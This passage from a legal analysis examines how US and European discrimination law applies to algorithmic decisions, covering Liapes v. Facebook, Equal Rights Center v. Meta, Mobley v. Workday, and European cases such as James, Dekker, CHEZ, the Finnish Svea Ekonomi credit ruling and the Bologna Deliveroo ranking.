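This comparison covers one ad and three audiences, but the variance under the job and credit labels stayed above the 10% limit for housing every time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that the system is also restricted to Meta's own platforms. As an alternative, it discusses splitting the ad budget to counteract the skew, which any advertiser could do.

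### *Liapes v. Facebook*

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Californian, wanted life insurance, but Facebook didn't show her some ads for it because of her sex or age. One ad, for example, went only to men aged 30 to 49, and another only to people aged 25 to 45. She sued Meta under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating. A claim like hers requires proof of intentional discrimination, which California courts describe as "willful, affirmative misconduct", so she could not win by proving a disparity alone.

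Facebook argued that its tools were neutral because the default audience was all adults and advertisers chose whether to narrow it. On this view, the delivery algorithm at most affected some groups more than others. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case.

In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed. Liapes had alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had not restricted the audience by either. The judges held that tools which "expressly rely" on those characteristics are not neutral, so they did not have to infer intent from effects. Evidence of skewed audiences, including a study that matches the one by Ali and colleagues, could support her case, but her case did not depend on it.

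Facebook's wish to show people relevant ads made no difference to the court. It explained that a business may offer a discount to anyone who brings a coupon, because any customer could do that, but may not offer one only to women. "The quest for profit maximization can never serve as an excuse" for prohibited discrimination, it added, quoting an earlier case about age-based prices on the dating app Tinder. Under the opinion, it was enough that Facebook designed and used a tool that sorts people by sex, whether or not anyone there wanted women to go without insurance.

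The ruling came before either side had presented evidence, and the judges had to assume that Liapes's allegations were true. If the algorithm turned out not to use sex or age as inputs, the court's main reason for finding that the tool was not neutral would no longer hold.

The law professor Eric Goldman objects to the ruling more broadly. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), he warns that it could make any ad network liable for targeting by age or gender, and complains that the court ignored how routinely insurers use both to price life insurance. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) urged the California Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that some correlation between ad delivery and protected characteristics is inevitable on a platform of Facebook's size, so the decision amounts to strict liability.

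That overstates the holding, because the court relied on the alleged use of age and gender, not on correlation alone. ICLE has a better point about the cost of litigation. Users can't inspect the algorithm, so a plaintiff who alleges that it uses her sex may have little evidence beyond a skewed audience. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*, an announcement by Outten & Golden, a law firm representing Liapes.

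### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

The next case concerns race, which Facebook does not require users to report. In its *Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit colleges' ads to Black users and public colleges' ads to white users. The group relies on the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act, which forbids businesses to deny anyone equal enjoyment of their services "wholly or partially for a discriminatory reason". The service here is the delivery of personalized ads.

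Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the group had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Judge Yvonne Williams refused in July 2025. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she called the allegation that Meta denies Black users equal service because of their race "archetypal". But in addressing Meta's argument about intent, she discussed only disparate impact. She found it enough that the group had identified a practice, a disparity and a causal link between them. The closest she came to discussing Meta's state of mind was mentioning the allegation that it "knowingly employs" its algorithm.

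Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* reads the order as upholding claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Williams dismissed none of the claims, which fits that reading, but she did not explain what would make the steering intentional. An undated page from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, lists the case as ongoing.

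In both lawsuits, Meta also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. Both courts rejected the defense. The California judges compared Facebook to a roommate-finding site that had made users state their preferences about a roommate's sex and then filtered listings accordingly. Williams held that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from anything the colleges had said in their ads. The rulings let the claims proceed on the basis that the steering was Meta's own act, so at this stage Meta can't attribute it to an advertiser that never asked for it.

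### When running the system is disparate treatment

If Meta gives a model each user's sex and trains it to predict clicks, the company has decided that sex may count whenever it improves the predictions. It can decide this without anyone deciding that women should miss ads for lumber jobs. An employment agency would be doing the same if it told its staff to consider a client's sex whenever that helped them guess which vacancies would interest her. The agency would have adopted a policy of sorting people by sex, even if it had no idea which vacancies women would miss as a result.

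*Manhart*, in which a pension fund used sex only to predict cost, supports treating such a policy as intentional. A court would not have to look for a hidden purpose, as the Court did in *Feeney*, because a rule that uses sex is not neutral.

This argument works only if sex is an input and affects the predictions. Meta could reply that a user's profile adds little to the predictions when the model already has years of her clicks. Changing only the sex on a user's profile and rerunning the model would settle this, but none of the outside auditors could do so because they saw only the audiences.

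If Meta has removed sex from the inputs, the argument for disparate treatment is much weaker. The 2018 discussions alleged by the Justice Department suggest that Facebook expected its models to find substitutes for sex, but under *Feeney* that knowledge would not be enough to prove intent without further evidence, such as evidence that engineers kept a feature because it tracked sex. And if the model relies only on a user's own clicks, Meta can say it is responding to her behavior and not her sex, at least where earlier discrimination did not affect what she had the chance to click on.

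Job ads raise a further problem, because Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions. Someone who wasn't shown a job ad would have to argue that Meta is one of these or an employer's agent. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* makes the agent argument about a hiring vendor.

She might also point to Meta's variance reduction system, which can reduce skew. If the hair-product test is representative, Meta applies it far more weakly to job ads than to housing ads, which would show that Meta could do more about the disparity. But the stronger correction makes ads more expensive, so Meta could plausibly be limiting the correction to save money, not because it wants women or Black users to miss out.

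## Mobley v. Workday: a hiring vendor sued over its screening software

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications on their websites, and that he was rejected every time. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Unum received his application at 12:55 a.m. and rejected him at 1:50 a.m.

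Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, in February 2023. He alleged that its software discriminates by race, age and disability, and that it learned from biased data. He also alleged that the personality tests some employers required put people with depression at a disadvantage. Workday denies all wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided who is right. In the early rulings, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide whether they would give him a legal claim.

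### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

Federal job discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin, who sits on the federal trial court for northern California, agreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency. An agency has to "procure" employees, which means finding candidates for an employer. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and came across Workday's software only when he applied.

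But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin read this as covering an outside company that takes over a job employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated that job to its software. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and some of his rejections came in the middle of the night.

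Lin saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to people. In *Spirt*, an appeals court had held a pension administrator liable as an employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly takes part. This test is awkward for the intent requirement, because the more a program works out its own criteria for rejecting people, the easier it is to call the vendor an agent and the less likely it is that anyone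 at the vendor chose those criteria.

### A rule that only the vendor knows about

Before a hearing in May 2024, Lin sent the parties written questions, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green has quoted. One concerned a vendor that intentionally sells employers a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. At the hearing, she asked Workday about a version in which the employers don't know what the tool does. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. Lin reasoned that if the law didn't cover the vendor either, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

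In this example, only the vendor intends to discriminate, but its customer is the one refusing to hire people. Treating the vendor as the customer's agent solves the problem, because the vendor then counts as an "employer" and is liable for its own intent. The customer might be liable too. In *Staub*, the hospital had to answer for the motive of a supervisor who was its agent, and a customer might likewise have to answer for the motive of a vendor that is its agent. Lin did not need to decide this because Mobley had sued only Workday.

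The solution works because the hypothetical vendor knows what it is selling. Suppose instead that the tool learned to mark down graduates of these colleges from the records of recruiters who rarely hired them, and that the vendor never checked for this. The vendor would still be an agent, but it would have no discriminatory intent to be liable for. Under *Feeney*, it would not acquire that intent just by discovering the penalty and selling the tool anyway.

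The customer can also be the one with discriminatory intent. Mobley alleged that one Workday product, the Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavors candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. (Workday says the product only connects employers to other companies' AI features.) If Mobley is right, the employer's recruiters may be prejudiced while nobody at Workday is. A rejected applicant could try to hold the employer liable for its recruiters' motives, but those recruiters may never have seen her application. She would also first have to find out which of her rejections happened this way.

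### What became of the intentional claims

Besides disparate impact, Mobley alleged that Workday had intentionally discriminated by race and age. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in the 2024 order without leave to amend, meaning that Mobley could not simply rewrite and refile them. He may ask to restore them if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, reveals that Workday meant to discriminate. Some summaries of the case wrongly say that these claims survived, perhaps partly because the order once refers to "disparate treatment claims" in the middle of a passage about disparate impact.

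Workday had argued that Mobley never disclosed his race or age when he applied, but Lin rejected this argument. Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse and a 1995 graduation date, and he had alleged that hiring software can infer protected characteristics from such facts, an inference that researchers have since tested in language models. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could infer that he was Black and over 40, and also that he was qualified for the jobs.

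Mobley's intentional discrimination claims failed because he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended the outcome. He argued that the company was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects. Judge Lin replied that under the case law of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers, it is not enough that an employer was "merely aware" of a policy's adverse consequences for a group.

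Lin looked for intent only in the company. She didn't discuss whether software that infers an applicant's race and lowers his score because of it has treated him worse because of race, whatever Workday wanted. *Manhart*, where the pension fund's formula was enough to show discrimination, offers some support for the argument that it has, and the order doesn't rule that argument out. But the fund's formula named sex, and Samantha Liapes had alleged that Facebook's algorithm expressly relied on users' age and gender. Mobley alleged only that Workday's software could infer his race and age from other information. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools may have learned to rely on them.

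To avoid dismissal of his intentional discrimination claims, Mobley would have needed to allege different facts, most directly that Workday gave applicants' race or age to its software or set it to prefer younger people. He could also have alleged that someone at Workday kept graduation year as a feature because it helped exclude older applicants. Indirect evidence might have been enough at this stage, such as customers asking for fewer older candidates and Workday complying.

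An applicant who is rejected by an automated email at 1:50 a.m. has no way to know any of this. Someone rejected by a human recruiter may remember a remark from the interview or find out who got the job. Mobley could not say who was hired for any of the positions.

In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over bias-testing data that the plaintiffs wanted in discovery, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet".

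The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the reports are relevant to whether it knew about possible disparities. But the reports would again be evidence of knowledge, and the plaintiffs need evidence of purpose. The privilege ruling also lets vendors test a model through their lawyers and keep the results secret, instead of either risking disclosure or remaining ignorant. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to organize their testing this way.

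### A case about effects

All the claims that have survived Workday's motions to dismiss allege disparate impact, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen notes. In 2024, Lin found that Mobley had identified a practice (screening with Workday's algorithms), a disparity, and a plausible causal link. She compared his rejections to a single employer turning away over 100 qualified applicants who were all Black, over 40, and depressed. She cited the timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in the training data, and Amazon's abandoned résumé tool as support for causation.

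That was enough for a complaint, but it would be thin evidence at a trial. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that over 27 million job offers followed, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If someone had a 7.6% chance each time, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be:

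0.924¹⁰⁰ = 0.0004

Someone with a 3% chance of success on each application has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. With hundreds of millions of applications a year, many people of every race and age must have long runs of rejections. To show that the software is responsible, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants.

In May 2025, Lin took a step toward such a comparison. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations", so that they could choose to join his age claim. Workday said that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, and that Workday itself made no recommendations.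 Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match, for example as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person with a "low" rating might count as having been denied a recommendation.

Lin held that the claims were similar enough to proceed together because the main question, whether Workday's AI system disadvantages people over 40, has the same answer for everyone in the group. Individual qualifications mattered less than in a disparate treatment case, where each plaintiff must show that they were qualified. In a disparate impact case, applicants who want a court to stop a practice need only show that it made them compete on unequal terms and that they intend to apply again.

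Workday also said there was no way to tell how old applicants were. Lin suggested using graduation years or work history to identify people over 40. Mobley says the software can infer age from the same facts.

Workday then challenged the age claim by arguing that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims, as the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held. It pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants. It also relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled for the applicants, as she had already done in a footnote in 2024. She replied that the earlier decision she was following hadn't depended on deference, and that courts could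 still find an agency's view persuasive, as she found the EEOC's. In July she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit right away, Law360 reported.

Her ruling of June 22, 2026 added claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for people who live and apply for jobs outside California. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In 2024, Mobley had accused Workday of helping its customers break the same law, but Lin dismissed that claim, which required him to show that Workday knew they were discriminating. Under the newer claims, Workday would be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not a customer is liable.

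In the same ruling, Lin let a cancer survivor with asthma pursue a disability claim that Lin had dismissed in March because it didn't explain how the software discriminated. The plaintiff had amended the claim to allege that the tools can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as another example. So a plausible account of a proxy can be enough for a disparate impact claim to proceed, although a similar account of how software infers race from a college had not been enough to show intent. Lin dismissed on procedural grounds a claim of bias against Asian Americans.

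The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory of vendor liability, but in September 2025 it told its staff to close all investigations of disparate impact claims. The Justice Department now takes a narrow view of disparate impact liability. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

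In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes that the plaintiffs are challenging one practice with one effect. It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer can configure the features or leave them off. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data had no ages in it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs have not yet shown the disparity their age claim depends on.

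Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This would damage the plaintiffs' case if it holds up, but the comparison relies on their own declarations, so it can't rule out a smaller effect that would show up only in the scores of many applicants. To detect such an effect, the plaintiffs need data from Workday's customers. The magistrate judge ruled in May that Workday does not control this data and can't be made to produce it, but some of the customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get it from Workday.

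## European direct discrimination: a swimming pool, a credit score and liability without intent

Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming at the council pool in Eastleigh, England. The council let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and her husband had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, and nobody suggested that it wanted men to be worse off.

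Mr James sued for direct discrimination on grounds of sex. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because it thought the case depended on the council's reason for charging him, which was not his sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed the decision by three votes to two. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the ruling makes intention, motive, reason and purpose irrelevant. A court only has to ask whether the claimant would have received the same treatment but for his sex. A woman of 61 would have swum for free, so the council had discriminated.

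The US Supreme Court made much the same comparison in *Manhart*, but the pension fund's schedule in that case explicitly used sex, while Eastleigh's rule used only pension age. An American court could have treated Eastleigh's rule as neutral and looked for a discriminatory purpose, as in *Feeney*, and it would have found none.

In the same year, the European Court of Justice decided *Dekker*. A Dutch training centre's hiring committee considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse her benefits during maternity leave. The Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. It made no difference that the centre's motive was financial or that no men had applied. Dekker did not have to prove that anyone was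 at fault.

### Two routes to direct discrimination

*James* and *Dekker* were both decided on the criterion used. If a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, a court does not have to examine anyone's thinking. The other way to establish direct discrimination is to show that a protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker's mental process, consciously or not.

The UK Supreme Court distinguished these routes in a 2009 case about JFS, a Jewish school in London with more applicants than places. The school gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognized as Jewish. The office did not recognize one boy, because his mother had converted to Judaism under non-Orthodox rabbis. The school's reasons were religious, and the judges did not accuse it of racism in the everyday sense. Five of the nine still found direct race discrimination, because the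 criterion depended on a child's descent from a Jewish mother.

Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, also cites the JFS judgment for the rule that someone who loses out because of a manager's implicit bias can claim direct discrimination. She notes that the EU's Court of Justice has not recognized this rule as explicitly. So even when a court examines the decision-maker's mental processes, direct discrimination does not require intent in the American sense. A manager who marks women down without realizing it discriminates directly, even though he or she has no purpose of harming them.

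*CHEZ* (2015) shows what can serve as evidence of such a mental process. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, but at head height elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma herself, could not read her meter. The Court of Justice held that she could still complain of discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The discrimination would be direct if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian judges, but pointed to the company's assertions that Roma were mostly responsible for the tampering and to its failure to produce evidence of any tampering.

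Two years later, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of Jyske Finans, a Danish lender that had asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. The court held that country of birth has no direct or inextricable link with ethnic origin, as nobody can presume that each country has only one ethnic group. A lender whose model relied on country of birth could make the same argument.

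The UK Supreme Court set another limit in 2018, when it ruled for a Northern Irish bakery that had refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The judges distinguished the bakers' objection to the message from any objection to the customer. Michael Potter argues in a Discrimination Law Association briefing (2018) that the ruling casts doubt on whether a person's conscious or subconscious mental processes can make an action discriminatory. If he is right, claimants would have to rely more on the criterion applied.

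### Why the label matters

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some forms of bias in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination. Most writers treat biased software as a problem of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Adams-Prassl and his colleagues argue that this narrow focus is undesirable and legally flawed.

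Amazon's résumé tool, which marked down graduates of two women's colleges, is a plausible case of direct discrimination. If the colleges admitted only women, only women could lose points this way. Mr James's argument would then work for a rejected graduate, and she would not have to show that anyone at Amazon wanted the penalty or knew about it. The argument fits the tool's other penalty, for the word "women's", less well because a man's résumé might mention coaching a women's team.

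The label matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination. Under the test as Kelly-Lyth describes it, an employer needs a legitimate aim, and its method must be suitable for that aim, be the least discriminatory option available, and strike an acceptable balance between the employer's interests and the worker's. Saving money is unlikely to count as a legitimate aim. But she reports an argument by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker that the predictive task itself will often be one, and that an accurate model will probably do better than any alternative that relies on human judgment. On this view, accurate models would usually be lawful however unevenly they affected different groups.

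Kelly-Lyth doesn't think courts have to accept that. If biased managers wrote the reviews that a model learned to predict, its accuracy may only mean that it predicts their bias well. She wants courts to ask why the features it relies on are appropriate, instead of accepting a high accuracy score. Her reading of the legislation is reasonable, but she concedes that existing case law may not support it.

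A defendant cannot use this argument in a direct discrimination case. The main exception in employment is for a genuine occupational requirement, which Kelly-Lyth describes as a high bar. Statistical accuracy is not a defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that using sex to set insurance premiums is incompatible with equal treatment, even though sex helps predict claims. So Europe and the United States agree about the open use of sex, and the difficult cases involve substitutes for it.

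### Proxy capacity and proxy use as a legal test

Weerts and colleagues, three of whom wrote *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn the criterion route into a test for models. They borrow Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity (how well a feature reveals a protected characteristic) and proxy use (how much the model's output depends on that feature). A claimant would have to show both that the feature is inextricably linked to the characteristic and that the model's use of it led to worse treatment.

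British judges apply a strict version of the capacity requirement. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has the characteristic. Eastleigh's rule met this requirement because it disadvantaged only men, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64. Membership of the support group in the insurer example would not meet it, because nine of the 69 members didn't carry the mutation. The 40 carriers who never joined would not affect that result.

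The Court of Justice seems to accept a looser fit. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief is not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be, because some religions require a head covering. The match is not exact, since someone could wear a large sign for purely political reasons. Weerts and colleagues think the successful cases share a deterministic link rather than a statistical one. Mr James would have reached pension age but for his sex, and a Muslim woman would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. They acknowledge that no court has stated this explicitly.

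To see what an inextricable link might look like in data, they examined a well-known dataset on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. It has a column for each person's relationship to the householder:

| Entry | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,715 | 1 |
| Wife | 3 | 2,328 |
| Not in family | 6,713 | 5,870 |

The association between this column and sex was only 0.271 on a standard measure where 1 would mean that the two were interchangeable. The column reveals little about the sex of people who are not in the family, which lowers the figure. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure could miss that "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly. The same dataset contains 23 people from Laos, all in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this link, because 23 people are too few and because of the ruling in Jyske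 Finans.

Several features can also form a proxy together. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, a graduate's school and graduation year can together show that he is a man, though neither reveals much alone. Similarly, a model that marks down older graduates of a former girls' school harms only women. A model that rewards older graduates of the former boys' school is a harder case under the British test, because nearly all other men don't get the reward either.

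Searching for such combinations creates a problem of its own, which Weerts and colleagues mention and some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose half the applicants are women, and an auditor checks 10,000 combinations of features that each pick out five unrelated people. By chance alone, all five will be women in about

10,000 × 0.5⁵ = 312

of them. The auditor would need a reason why the combination goes with sex, or a second set of applicants to test it on.

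Proxy use must also meet a threshold. Courts often ask whether the claimant would have fared better but for the characteristic, though this test alone does not decide the case. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. The tribunal found that she lost her job solely because of the breakup, so her sex was part of the background rather than a reason for the dismissal. Weerts and colleagues therefore require the proxy to have had a "significant influence" on the outcome, though it need not have been the main cause.

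That phrase is hard to apply when a penalty is small. The warehouse applicant lost 24 points, which put her below the cut-off of 60, so the influence was plainly significant. If the penalty were only a fifth of a point, most women would get the same result. But a woman who scored 59.9 would have scored 60.1 as a man, so the penalty would lose her the interview. Weerts and colleagues expect claimants to do best when they can show that they were personally worse off. By that standard she has a case, but the other women may not.

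The test has limits, several of them acknowledged in the paper that proposes it. Courts have identified inextricable links by intuition and not always consistently, so a model that doesn't meet both requirements may still discriminate directly. The test is meant to flag possible direct discrimination, not to certify that a model is lawful. It is also much easier to apply to columns in a table than to photographs or free text. To find out whether a model relies on skin colour in a photo, an investigator would need images that differ only in skin colour. The popular maps that highlight influential pixels don't show whether the model relied on the colour or on something else about the face.

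Weerts and colleagues leave out the mental-process route. Judges have decided those cases on their facts, asking whether a particular person acted on grounds such as race, and have never stated a clear test that would apply to a machine. Weerts and colleagues add that any test for implicit bias in a model will be hard to design when the training data come from an unequal world.

That leaves a large gap, which includes the warehouse manager's case. When he demanded higher test scores from women, he discriminated against them directly. A model that learns to predict his decisions may rely on verbs and hobbies, none of which exactly matches sex. In Europe, as in the United States, it is an open question whether his mental process still counts as part of the reason for the model's scores. A European claimant would at least not have to prove that he intended the later rejections.

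### A Finnish credit score

In July 2015, a Finnish man tried to buy something online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. It had scored him using statistics about gender, age, native language and place of residence, without assessing his own finances, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*. He was young, male and Finnish-speaking and lived in a sparsely populated area, each of which counted against him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he would have met the lender's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

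Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on March 21, 2018 that this was direct multiple discrimination. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The lender gave economic reasons for its scoring, according to Equinet, and its country manager told the broadcaster MTV Uutiset that credit decisions always rest on an overall assessment and that other companies use similar methods. None of this made the practice lawful, and the tribunal did not have to determine the lender's attitude toward men or Finnish speakers.

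This is an easy case for learned models, because the protected characteristics were among the inputs. If a lender deleted the language column, its model might still reconstruct native language from first names and home towns. Some Swedish speakers have Finnish first names, so the match would be imperfect and the case would look more like Jyske Finans's.

An older British case is closer to machine learning. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes how an employee of the medical school mentioned by Barocas and Selbst built its admissions program. He watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program until it matched them, which required negative weights for women and for applicants who weren't white. He only wanted to remove inconsistencies, but the Commission for Racial Equality concluded that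 the school had discriminated illegally. Today a training procedure would make the adjustments. Under *James*, it is hard to see why that should help the school if the finished program still contained those weights.

Unlike Derek Mobley, applicants in Finland also have a way to learn about their scoring. In a separate case, the country's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of its automated decision-making to a person who had complained, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Kelly-Lyth also points claimants to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

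### An Italian delivery ranking

Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their shifts for the following week on Mondays, and the company's software decided when each rider could start booking. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and everybody else from 5 p.m. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the last. The statistics depended on how often riders worked at peak times on weekends and how reliably they turned up for shifts they had booked. A rider who failed to log in from the delivery area within 15 minutes of the start of a shift was rated less reliable, whatever the reason.

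Three trade unions sued because a rider who went on strike would drop in the ranking. Italian courts count union membership and activity among the "personal beliefs" that discrimination law protects. In an order of December 31, 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) ruled for the unions. The judge wrote that discrimination operates objectively, regardless of the employer's intent.

But she found indirect discrimination, not direct. The software treated riders who were on strike the same as riders who hadn't bothered to come, and she held that treating these different situations alike was discriminatory. Deliveroo had argued that it did not know why riders missed shifts and did not want to know. The judge replied that it could take off its blindfold when it wished, since it already corrected the statistics of riders who had had certain accidents or whose app had crashed. Ignoring every other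 reason was therefore a deliberate choice. In the United States, even with a finding like that, the unions would still have to prove that Deliveroo chose the rule because it hurt strikers. In Bologna the finding helped the unions, but they could have won without it.

Deliveroo could have justified the system but failed to, because it argued little more than that the riders were self-employed. It also never explained how the software calculated the statistics. Under Italian law, a claimant only has to present facts, including statistics, from which a court can presume discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. The court held Deliveroo's silence against it when the parties disputed whether late cancellations lowered a rider's ranking. The court awarded €50,000 in damages, according to IOE's *Italy*, although Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking in November.

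Two equality bodies have since examined a learned model, though their findings don't bind anyone as a court judgment would. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook discriminated by sex in showing job ads. In October, France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion and classed the discrimination as indirect. That classification is understandable, since outsiders could see the skewed audiences but not which features had produced them.

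### Where direct discrimination ends

The Bologna ruling shows that the "but for" question cannot by itself separate direct from indirect discrimination. Piccininni (2022), in *Counterfactual fairness*, draws the case as a causal graph in which striking leads to a missed shift and the missed shift leads to a lower score. He observes that the judge in effect compared a rider's ranking with what it would have been if the rider had not gone on strike. But for the strike, the rider would have turned up and kept his ranking. The House of Lords asked the same question about Mr James and got the same answer, yet his case was direct discrimination and the riders' case was indirect.

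An obvious way to separate the two cases is by who else the rule hurts. Only men lost out at the pool, while Deliveroo's rule also hurt riders who overslept. But the result then depends largely on whether a rule's criterion matches the protected group exactly, and the criteria that models learn rarely do. At the hypothetical Hospital B, the model used a district that was 80% Black as a stand-in for race. Under the British test, this would be indirect discrimination because the district also had White patients, so the hospital could try to justify it.

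A model could infer each applicant's sex with 95% accuracy and mark down everyone it classed as a woman. It would also mark down the few men it misclassified, so the people losing points would no longer exactly match the women. It would be odd if these errors took the model outside the rule. *CHEZ* suggests that they should not, since Nikolova could complain although she was not Roma, but she relied on the company's reasons for choosing her district.

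If courts tried to avoid this result by relaxing the requirement, they would face the objection that they were erasing the line between direct and indirect discrimination. Almost any useful feature correlates somewhat with sex, race or age. An employer that prefers experienced supervisors disadvantages younger applicants, and it should have the chance to explain why experience matters. If a strong correlation were enough for direct discrimination, the employer would usually lose that chance.

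The mental-process route can cover inexact proxies, but only when a person chose them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that wants to keep out people with dark skin. It finds that 90% of people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin, and it rejects that group. This is still direct discrimination, even though the other 10% don't have dark skin, because the company picked the group on account of skin colour. If a model had arrived at the same combination while predicting loan defaults, nobody would have picked the group for its skin colour.

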